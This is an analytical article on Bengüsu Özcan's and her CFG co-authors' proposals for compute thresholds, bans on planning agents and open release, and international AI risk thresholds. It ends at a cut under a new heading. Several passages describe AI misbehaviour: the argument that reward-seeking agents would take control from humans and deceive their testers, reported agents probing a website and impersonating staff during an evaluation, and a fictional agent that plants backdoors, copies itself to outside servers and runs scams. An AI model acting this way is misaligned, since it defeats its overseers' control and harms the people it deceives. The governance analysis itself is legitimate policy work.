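# Bengüsu Özcan's proposals for global coordination on advanced AI risks

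## Who is Bengüsu Özcan, and what did she first ask governments to agree on?

Bengüsu Özcan is a researcher at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that advises decision-makers on fast-changing technologies. She works on the governance of advanced AI, CFG's term for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, focusing on international coordination and scenario planning. According to her CFG profile page, *Bengüsu Özcan*, she has a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering and psychology from Sabancı University and a master's in quantitative methods in the social sciences from Columbia University, where she wrote her thesis on how users perceive recommendation algorithms. Before joining CFG, she worked as a recruitment analyst for a high-performance computing start-up with an AI safety mission, and she spent a year in a futures-research network at the Copenhagen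 Institute for Futures Studies. She has published several books in Turkish and a science-fiction novel in English, *Ancient Man* (2022).

She wrote her main texts on coordination with colleagues. The earliest, *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024), made five demands of the governments about to meet in Seoul. It dates from May 2024, when the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) was still called the International Center for Future Generations. The original PDF lists Eva Behrens, David Janků, Özcan and Max Reddel as authors, but CFG's web version omits Behrens. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compared AI with four safety-critical industries. They used that comparison again in CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, written for the Paris summit of February 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and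 colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025 and co-written with Jakob Graabak and Sam Bogerd, set out five scenarios for how the technology may develop.

### Compute, thresholds and the first summit

Developers train an AI model by feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The largest training runs now take more than 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which special rules apply.

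Regulators can also set a capability threshold, which draws the line at something a model can do, such as copying itself or helping to make a pathogen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a more direct option, a risk threshold, which specifies how much risk is too much. In its example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A red line prohibits a use or behaviour outright, whatever safeguards the developer offers, whereas crossing a threshold often just triggers extra duties. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms, and the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists red lines as one type of threshold. The Seoul recommendations also mix the two, since a model above 10^25 FLOP would face regulation and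 its developer could not release it openly at all.

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, with representatives of 28 countries and of leading companies. The governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. South Korea hosted the second meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024. Behrens and colleagues saw a gap for that meeting to fill, because the signatories had accepted that some AI systems pose catastrophic risks but had no agreed criteria for identifying those systems.

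### The ban on long-term planning agents

Özcan and her co-authors asked governments to prohibit the development of long-term planning agents (LTPAs) until developers know how to build ones that people can understand and fully control. They define an LTPA as an AI system that can devise and carry out complex, multi-step strategies, guided partly by rewards that humans assign and partly by internal goals that it generates itself and its makers cannot see. These goals could diverge from what people intended, and in their view current tests can neither document nor predict them. They describe the ban as precautionary, arguing that safety measures should come before the technology and that the benefits of LTPAs would still be available later.

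The term probably comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Science* published the article on 5 April 2024, less than seven weeks before the summit, and the Seoul paper's definition of LTPAs links to a document on Michael Cohen's website. Cohen and colleagues argue that if an AI system's objective is to maximise its reward and humans can withhold that reward, a system that plans well enough has a strong incentive to take that power from them if it gets the chance. It also has an incentive to deceive them, so tests on a sufficiently capable system are unlikely to reveal the danger. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such systems, and they want mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

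The two proposals are similar but differ in ways that matter for enforcement. Cohen and colleagues limit their ban to "sufficiently capable" agents and worry most about ones that plan far more effectively than humans. The Seoul definition sets no capability threshold. Cohen and colleagues also tie their rules to resources, which an inspector can find and count. Under the Seoul wording, a regulator would have to show that a system has hidden goals of its own, using tests that its authors consider unfit for the purpose.

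This leaves the scope of the Seoul ban very unclear. Behrens and colleagues mention Devin, an autonomous software engineer, among the breakthroughs since Bletchley. If any system that carries out multi-step plans is an LTPA, the ban would have covered Devin and every coding agent since, but if the regulator must first prove that a system has opaque goals, it may cover nothing. *Position* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, suggests avoiding this problem by regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which at least leave a measurable trace.

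Agents are hard to count, because one model can run any number of them at once, but governments and evaluators now treat them as ordinary working tools. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes as the first template focused on agents. The framework sets out how organisations should govern agents and does not try to stop their development. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A ban with the higher bar from *Science* might still allow such agents, but the Seoul wording, read broadly, would outlaw them. Control also remains a worry. Epoch AI reported that AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff in October 2026, during another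 company's alignment evaluation, though they reached no private data.

### High-risk status from 10^25 FLOP

Özcan and her co-authors wanted governments to classify every model trained on 10^25 FLOP or more as high-risk and regulate it as such. They argue that highly capable models need far more compute than other models, and that compute can be measured. A compute threshold would therefore cover only a small number of models, give all countries the same baseline and leave the rest of the industry alone. The authors took the threshold from existing law. The EU AI Act used 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26.

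The American order is no longer in force, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), but the European threshold is. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most advanced models, order a provider to reduce risks, withdraw a model from the market or impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, according to its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges the Commission to designate a biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. The Seoul proposal uses only compute as its criterion, so it would not cover a model like that.

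The "small number" of models has also grown. As of about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Many of the compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores, with a typical error of a factor of two. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. The total for late 2026 is therefore probably above 50, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's list includes the original GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is no longer at the frontier. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold.

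CFG has given two answers on whether the threshold should move up or down. In the main text, it writes that governments must periodically lower the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A note at the top of the web version, absent from the original PDF, explains that 10^25 stands for the "unknown frontier" of AI and that the threshold should go up once people consider the models above it safe. The page doesn't explain how the two statements fit together.

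They can be reconciled if the threshold is meant to identify models with a certain level of ability, and FLOP is only a proxy for that ability. If developers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the compute, the threshold must fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms instead stay the same and evaluators establish that all models are safe up to an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP, the threshold should rise to 10^27. If both happen, it should be 10^26. Whether the threshold rises or falls overall therefore depends on whether evidence of safety grows faster than algorithms improve.

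However, this reconciliation requires somebody to measure ability and certify safety before anyone can set the compute threshold, and the proposal uses compute because it was easier to measure. It names no body to make that judgement and no test for it. A regulator who raised the threshold because a 2024 model proved safe would also allow a 2026 model trained on the same compute. The older model's safety is weak evidence about the newer one, because better algorithms will have made the newer one more capable.

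In practice, the pressure has been to raise the European threshold, largely because of the number of models it would cover, a reason CFG gives in neither place. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The Act allows updates but contains no formula for them, and when Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026, the Commission had not committed to one.

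Training compute has also become a weaker guide to a model's ability than it was in 2024. Reasoning models do a lot of extra calculation while answering, and *Beyond Training* finds no obligation on that calculation in either the European or the American rules.

### The ban on open release

Özcan and co-authors define open-sourcing as making a model's source code and weights (its trained parameters) openly accessible, so that anyone can run or modify it. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of money and expertise, but misusing a finished one can cost little. They listed persuasion, powerful bioweapons and cyberattacks as dangers, and considered the distribution of such models a matter of national and global security. They therefore proposed a ban on open release at 10^25 FLOP and above, with a security protocol for open-sourcing to follow at later summits. They expected little harm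 to science, since most research that relies on open models uses smaller ones.

A standard approximation shows whom this would have affected:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training: each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

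6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Epoch AI's estimate. It is nearly four times the threshold, so the limit would have stopped Meta from publishing the weights in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. The 70-billion-parameter version comes to about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same number of tokens and would have been legal.

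The same calculation puts a more recent model just below the line. The Chinese company DeepSeek builds its V4 series as a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network. The convention for such models, which *UberWeb* (2026) follows, is to count only the active parameters. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* reports that the open-weight V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That makes about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% below the line. Later stages of training, which the EU's cumulative count includes, might push it over. If they do not, the ban would have blocked a Llama model from 2024 but allowed a far stronger one two years later. This is the best argument for the authors' view that the line has to be lowered.

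Lowering it would have much greater drawbacks now than in 2024. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, and that companies were turning to them because they are cheap. A ban without China's agreement would have left these models in circulation.

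The danger the authors described is still real. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open models about four months behind closed ones in general ability, and six to seven months behind in cyber skills. In October 2026, its researchers used one of these open models, GLM-5.3, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

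### The summits, and what Seoul adopted

Behrens and colleagues also wanted governments to hold summits twice a year and to name the host of the one after France's. A regular schedule would make the forum predictable and help governments keep up with a field that changes within months. They wanted the summits to keep their focus on catastrophic risk, meaning large-scale malicious use, an international AI arms race and accidents with systems beyond human control. They argue that these harms cross borders and come only from the most advanced models, so a forum devoted to them would leave countries free to govern most of the AI sector themselves.

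Both wishes came true only briefly. The Seoul summit took place six months after Bletchley, but the Paris summit did not follow for another nine months. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argues that the Paris meeting abandoned the earlier caution for "boosterism".

At Seoul, governments adopted neither ban and set no compute figure. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* quotes, they recognised that they had a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Industry made more concrete promises. Sixteen organisations signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks, their own policies on dangerous capabilities, before the Paris summit. The commitments also called for thresholds of intolerable risk, as Tech Policy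 Press notes, so for the time being companies would set the limits that Behrens and colleagues had wanted governments to set. The ministers had not decided what their thresholds would measure or how high they would be. Behrens and Özcan addressed both questions in their recommendations for Paris, which contain neither ban.

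## Why does she want international risk thresholds, and how would they work?

Özcan's argument for thresholds draws on industries that have long used them. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, from late 2024, Behrens and Özcan studied how governments limit the risks of nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and what AI governance could learn from them. They accept that no other industry shares all of advanced AI's main features. They chose these four because advanced AI could cause large-scale, irreversible harm that is hard to predict and could cross borders. All four can injure the public and have well-developed systems for assessing risk, and accidents in nuclear power and aviation in particular can affect other countries.

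Governments often built these systems only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed, and the thalidomide scandal of the 1950s and 1960s led to modern drug regulation. Behrens and Özcan want governments to act before an AI disaster happens.

### Numerical limits and the British alternative

According to Behrens and Özcan, nuclear operators in the United States must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the expected frequency of core damage is below 10^-4 per reactor-year, and that of large radioactive releases below 10^-6. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times lower, at 10^-5 (misprinted as "105" in their report). In American aviation, the probability of a critical system failure must stay below one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would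 go more than 300,000 years on average before such a failure.

A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so the risk adds up across a fleet. If a country has 100 reactors, each exactly at the American limit, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year is:

100 × 10^-4 = 0.01

That is one per century. If the reactors fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years is:

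1 − (1 − 10^-4)^4,000 ≈ 33%

Even a fleet that meets the American standard has a one in three chance of damaging a reactor core over four decades. At the French limit, the chance would be about 4%.

Britain relies more than the United States on a rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), although Koessler and colleagues also give British nuclear limits of 10^-4 and 10^-6 per plant-year. Under ALARP, the operator of a nuclear plant submits a safety case, a document that lists the hazards and argues that the cost of reducing them further would far outweigh the benefit. The regulator judges each plant separately. This case-by-case approach may suit AI better than a purely numerical rule because it can work where nobody can calculate the risk precisely, but it requires a regulator with enough expertise to dispute the company's claims.

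Medicines also need individual judgement. Regulators weigh each drug's benefits against its side effects and keep collecting data after it goes on sale, so their decision can change. Food regulators can often use simpler limits, such as the maximum pesticide residue in a product.

### What AI developers had published by October 2024

Behrens and Özcan then compared these practices with what AI developers had published by late October 2024, five months after the Seoul commitments. They used five criteria from the older industries: definite risk thresholds, a method for assessing risk, a method for treating it, accountability to outsiders, and continuous monitoring.

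They found five companies with a safety framework or something close to one. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had only described their policies in response to questions from the first summit. Another nine organisations, including Mistral AI and xAI, had published nothing comparable. The five frameworks differed widely:

| Company | Thresholds | Response to a dangerous result | Regular re-testing | Role of outsiders |
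|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels, defined up to level 3 | Halt development until safeguards for the next level are in place | Every 4x increase in effective compute and every three months | Experts help with evaluations |
| OpenAI | Low, medium, high, critical | Halt deployment at high, development at critical | Every 2x increase | Independent audits |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels in four areas | Halt both until mitigations are ready | Every 6x increase and every three months of fine-tuning | Some part in evaluations |
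| Naver | High or low risk, loosely defined | Halt deployment, restrict some uses | Every 6x increase and every three months | Help with adversarial testing |
| Inflection | None | No launch if a model fails internal standards | No fixed schedule | None specified |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If it rose 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two, not counting tests scheduled by date. No company expressed its thresholds as a probability and severity of harm, although some set scores that a model had to reach in technical safety tests. Outside checks could also fail. One evaluator was supposed to test the alignment of OpenAI's o1 model but did not have enough time.

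Behrens and Özcan illustrate the lack of a common standard with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, though their text mistakenly calls the example "model autonomy". They imagine a model that can help a science student create a pathogen. They write that Anthropic would halt both development and deployment. OpenAI would rate the model "high", which meant withholding it from users but allowed development to continue. It would stop development only at "critical", for example if the model enabled anyone at all to create a known CBRN threat. Behrens and Özcan worry that someone could steal a dangerous model even if the company never released it.

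The difference is real but smaller than they suggest, because they explain elsewhere in the report that Anthropic's halt would last only until the company met the safety standards for the next level. The comparison also soon became outdated, as OpenAI announced around the time of the Paris summit that it was revising its thresholds and safeguards.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The report's central finding is that AI reverses the usual roles of regulators and companies. In the other four industries, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and companies must prove they stay within the limit. Regulators inspect them repeatedly and can often withdraw a licence. AI developers set the acceptable level of risk themselves, choose the tests and decide what to do about the results. When Behrens and Özcan wrote the report, government institutes examined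 models only if developers voluntarily gave them access.

They overstate the contrast when they write that AI frameworks deal only with a model's initial release. Their own review mentions Anthropic's quarterly tests and Inflection's periodic reviews of systems already in use.

Behrens and Özcan argue that self-regulation is dangerous, citing the 2008 financial crisis, before which American regulators had trusted banks to manage their own risks. They also cite the two Boeing crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed more than 300 people. Boeing had withheld critical information about an automated flight-control feature from regulators and pilots. They conclude that rules need independent oversight. But the crashes also show a weakness in the system they want to copy, since aviation already had a government regulator and strict numerical limits. An AI regulator would depend on developers for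 information at least as much as aviation regulators depend on manufacturers.

The authors concede that no calculation can settle how much risk to accept. Only a complete ban would reduce the risk from advanced AI to zero, and it would also remove every benefit. The American nuclear regulator decided that a plant should pose no more risk to the surrounding population than other forms of energy production. Britain's Health and Safety Executive used risks people accept in everyday life, such as traffic accidents, as its benchmark.

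This concession helps their argument about inversion. Acceptable risk is a value judgement about how much danger the public should bear, and for what benefit, so somebody who answers to the public should make it. If it were a technical fact, a developer's engineers might be the best people to work it out. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds. But countries can reasonably disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which makes a single international threshold harder to justify.

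### The four recommendations for Paris

In its paper for the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the Centre for Future Generations made four recommendations based on this research. The PDF lists Behrens and Özcan as authors, but the web version lists only Özcan.

Özcan and her co-authors first wanted governments to agree that advanced AI needs standard international risk thresholds, and to commit to helping develop them after the summit. National AI safety institutes and companies would share information and a research agenda, and an organisation such as the OECD could chair the work. As a precedent, the paper claims that the four older industries define their thresholds internationally, but their own report describes a looser system. Many International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) standards are not legally binding and leave the specific thresholds to national authorities, which is why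 French and American limits can differ by a factor of ten. A common numerical threshold for AI would therefore go further than the international standards for nuclear power do.

The second recommendation was to set interim thresholds immediately and revise them as knowledge improves. Behrens and Özcan proposed three warning signs: a model can help with biological synthesis, replicate itself, or alter and improve its own code. They combined these with an upper limit on training compute. They gave no figure for it but mentioned the existing European and American compute thresholds. Experts would later make the qualitative thresholds quantitative where possible. Behrens and Özcan argued that reasonable but imperfect limits would protect the public better than none while researchers look for certainty.

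Governments had already promised part of this. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals on shared thresholds before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. They also named some capabilities that could pose severe risks, including autonomous replication and help with chemical or biological weapons.

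The interim thresholds are too vague to apply as they stand. The paper does not specify whether a model must both exceed the compute limit and show a dangerous capability. If both are required, the thresholds would not cover small biology models, and neither would the Seoul proposal. "Alter and improve its own code" could describe a coding agent that fixes a bug in the software it runs on, or a system that designs a more capable successor. The paper says that crossing a threshold signals "particularly significant risks", but does not specify whether the developer must then stop, add safeguards or notify a regulator.

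The third recommendation, a common terminology, would help with some of this. A working group would define terms such as "frontier AI", "deception" and "control", much as an expert group wrote the international scientific report. Definitions can change who has to comply. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* notes that some people define a "capability threshold" by capability alone, while others also count safeguards. A model that is able to explain how to make a pathogen, but has safeguards that reliably prevent it from doing so, would cross the threshold under the first definition and could stay below it under the second.

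Finally, Behrens and Özcan proposed that every participating country commit to creating a national AI regulator by the end of 2025. They modelled the division of labour on nuclear power, where the IAEA outlines which institutions a country should have and their duties, such as licensing and inspections, but leaves the details to each government. For AI, the summits would set and update the thresholds, and national regulators would apply them and check compliance. Over time, the network of AI safety institutes or an international organisation could develop into a more formal body and take over the summits' work.

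Countries could also issue "adequacy decisions" to spare developers repeated approvals. If one country with adequate AI laws had declared a model low-risk, others could admit it without further procedures. This only works if countries apply similar limits. A reactor with a core-damage risk of 5 × 10^-5 per year would pass in the United States but fail in France, so a French regulator that accepted American approvals would be giving up its stricter standard. For AI, the most lenient regulator deemed adequate could end up setting the standard for everyone.

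### Can anyone put a number on AI risk?

The main objection to these thresholds is that AI lacks the evidence behind the older limits. Even a nuclear regulator cannot confirm a risk of 10^-4 per reactor per year by counting accidents, because 100 reactors would have only one accident per century on average. Engineers instead calculate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and which combinations of failures would damage the core. They can test many of those parts separately.

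AI risk depends much more on what people do with the system. Suppose a model makes each attempt to create a pathogen 0.1 percentage points more likely to succeed. If ten groups try each year, the model adds 0.01 successes a year, the same as the rate of core damage in the fleet of 100 reactors. If a thousand groups try, it adds one a year. Researchers can estimate the model's effect by comparing people who work with and without it, but they can't learn how many groups will try by testing the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly contrasts a chemical spill, which is closely tied to its effects on health, with AI risks, which may be tied to capabilities or areas of knowledge.

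Experts debated the problem on 7 February 2025, at a session organised by the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute near Paris. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists speakers from the nuclear and aviation fields, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU AI Office. Under the heading "Beware the analogy", the OECD's summary gives two reasons for caution. Frontier AI is new and constantly changing, with little data on past incidents, and it has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when discussion of its thresholds began. That is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that the first numbers would be reliable.

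Behrens and Özcan reply that experts can set interim limits by consensus where experimental data are scarce, as they have in radiology and food safety. The radiology example supports this less than it seems to, because experts who set limits for low doses of radiation can extrapolate from harm measured at high doses, whereas nobody has comparable measurements of catastrophic harm from AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests using subjective probabilities where experts cannot agree on the likelihood of harm. These would at least make the uncertainty visible, though a regulator might struggle to defend a ban based on them.

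The survey gives some idea of what experts would accept. In September and October 2024, 166 of them rated statements about thresholds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average ratings below include the points most relevant to Behrens and Özcan's proposals:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Developers should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
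| A lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a problem | 1.23 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Other industries' thresholds may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Expert opinion should inform risk thresholds | 0.63 |
| Other industries' thresholds should inform risk thresholds | 0.61 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
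| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents clearly shared the authors' objection to letting companies set their own limits, and supported international harmonisation. They were less keen on leaving the decision to governments alone. They also favoured closer scrutiny over automatic prohibition, so they endorsed something weaker than a nuclear licence, which an operator can lose for exceeding the limit. The survey's organisers did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they admit that their questions may have implied that they are.

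Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a regulator would decide how much additional risk is tolerable, experts would estimate which capabilities could cause that much risk, and developers would test their models for those capabilities. The unreliable risk estimate would help set the threshold but would not directly determine what happens to each model. Behrens and Özcan work in the opposite order, starting with a list of worrying capabilities and leaving the numbers for later. This is quicker, but it postpones the value judgement that they think governments have to make. Many developers' frameworks also did not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

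### What happened at the Paris summit

The leaders in Paris adopted no risk thresholds. The OECD session was an official side event three days before the leaders met. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, reports that participants hastily organised presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He describes the summit's draft statement as vague and lacking firm commitments.

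The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, although both had signed the one in Seoul. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety". The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

Companies did more to keep their side of the Seoul agreement. By March 2025, twelve companies, including ten of the original sixteen signatories, had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR still counted twelve in December. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection. Behrens and Özcan had included Inflection's policy in their comparison.

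The published frameworks still did little to define acceptable risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Someone who rejects the comparison with older industries could reject these criteria, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company could reach 54% just by adopting the best practices its competitors already use. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly justifying the change.

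## Does she think international cooperation is likely, and what should Europe do without it?

Özcan does not estimate the probability of international cooperation in her texts. In *Advanced AI* (the July 2025 scenarios) and a companion essay, she and her co-authors argue that governing AI effectively will probably require a global framework, but they suspect that governments may only agree on one after a serious accident. In both texts, they want governments to prepare for several possible futures, and the essay pays particular attention to the EU.

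### How the authors built the scenarios

Özcan and colleagues gave each of their five scenarios two endings. They present these as plausible futures that policymakers can use to test their plans. They considered estimating how likely each one was but decided against it, so an event in a scenario is neither a forecast nor a recommendation.

According to the Centre for Future Generations, from August 2024 the team collected 25 factors that could shape AI's course and kept nine that were fairly independent of each other. They treated each factor as either happening or not, which gives 2^9 = 512 possible worlds. They then discarded combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on the drafts.

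The filtering relied heavily on judgement. For example, the team ruled out any world with an escalating US–China race but no automation of AI research, which removed 128 of the 512 combinations. This is debatable, since governments may race towards a technology they only expect to become powerful.

One of the nine factors is a binding agreement between at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict the development of models above a compute, risk or capability threshold. This closely resembles the goal of the summit papers. Only one of the ten endings, *Licensed utopia*, clearly includes such an agreement. That doesn't imply a 10% chance, because the authors chose the endings for their variety.

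The web edition, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, sorts the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced AI. These two variables are a rough guide, and the authors admit that they did not define them precisely.

| Scenario | Main story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and remains a useful but narrow tool | *A bright winter*: cheap, open AI spreads and society has time to adapt | *Decentralised mayhem*: hackers misuse open models on a huge scale |
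| Big AI | A few American companies dominate the market for AI agents | *The agent economy*: European and open models provide some competition | *Silicon blackmail*: American companies suspend services in the EU to resist regulation |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident pushes governments to cooperate | *Licensed utopia*: a global treaty licenses advanced AI | *Unstable pause*: a US–China deal starts to unravel |
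| Arms race | The United States and China build secret military AI projects | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan and the fighting escalates | *Multipolar world*: a nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce |
| Take-off | AI systems improve themselves faster than people can follow | *The cognitive revolution*: AI brings abundance, and people reflect on what they want | *Loss of control*: AI systems seize power |

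### How cooperation comes about in *Diplomacy*

At the start of *Diplomacy*, AI systems are improving faster than their developers' ability to control them. In 2026, the most cautious American company reports that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. This alarms experts but few politicians. Britain and Canada hold an AI Security Summit that September, where a working group starts studying how to verify future treaties. Chinese researchers attend, although the hosts have not formally invited their government.

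The turning point comes in late 2027, just after FrontierAI, a fictional market leader, releases an agent called Nova. Months earlier, Nova had planted hidden entry points in the company's systems while helping engineers improve its cybersecurity. When a user tells Nova to make quick money from cryptocurrency, it rediscovers one of these entry points, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams. The copies collect about $140,000 before FrontierAI, US Cyber Command and cloud companies shut them down.

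The sum is small, but the breach terrifies the public, and the US president asks companies to pause new releases. At a summit in Washington in 2028, governments pool money for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They also announce a Global AI Security Institute in London. The European Commission pledges 35% of the computing capacity in its new AI Gigafactories to safety and security research. Plans for a UN monitoring agency modelled on the IAEA remain vague, and companies soon return to building more capable systems.

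The United States and China only make a deal in 2029, after a second shock. The cautious company, EthosAI, announces that it cannot safely release its newest model, because one successful attempt to bypass its safeguards could help terrorists build a bioweapon. Its filters catch 95% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds after 14 tries:

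1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

EthosAI asks both governments to ban models above a certain capability threshold, including those that companies use only internally. The two presidents discuss this over a hotline that dates from the Nova breach. Neither will halt development at home, because each fears the other would carry on in secret. Instead, they stop companies from releasing more capable models to the public, and ban open release above 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the Seoul paper. They also promise to tighten data centre security. The release ban is easy to check, since each government can see what the other country's companies put on the market.

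In *Licensed utopia*, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI models, and within six months they solve the problem of models secretly pursuing their own goals. By late 2031, the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries have signed a treaty. Companies may develop models up to a capability threshold, which the members review every year and can raise by a supermajority. To get a licence, a company must use standard alignment techniques, accept audits and on-site inspections, and pay a fee and a 25% tax, which the members share. The IAEA enforces the rules. Global growth reaches 7% a year, but the few licensed companies become very powerful, and a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model.

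In *Unstable pause*, alignment research falls behind. New models no longer reason in text that people can read, and the release ban keeps independent scientists from studying the most capable ones. In July 2031, a new US president lets FrontierAI run research agents in classified data centres for a year. China does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat the pilot programmes as a race.

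The endings differ mainly because of a scientific breakthrough, and in *Licensed utopia* the treaty comes after it. By then, governments only have to agree on how to enforce safe methods and share the benefits, which is much easier than agreeing to stop while nobody knows how to continue safely. In *Unstable pause*, the US–China deal even slows safety research. The scenario therefore gives limited support to the idea that an agreement would itself make AI safe, though the research money governments pool in 2028 helps produce the breakthrough.

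### The same problem in *Arms race*

The technology in *Arms race* is similar, but neither government trusts the other enough to hold back. China steals American model weights in 2027, and in February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts off much of the power to China's main AI complex. That July, China proposes a pause on military AI and links the proposal to its actions in the Taiwan Strait. The United States refuses because it could not reliably verify compliance.

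In *Hot war*, Chinese troops land in Taiwan a month later. Automated systems order retaliatory strikes within seconds, and both countries attack each other's data centres. In *Multipolar world*, a Chinese blockade leads to a nuclear standoff, and the two governments accept a truce on military AI that they cannot properly verify. Outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories only after the truce. The EU gains so much influence through its role in the monitoring that it becomes a third power.

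The authors originally assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, and added the truce after feedback from experts. The truce complicates their argument about verification, because it suggests that frightened governments might sign first and work out inspections later.

### Can anyone check what happens inside a data centre?

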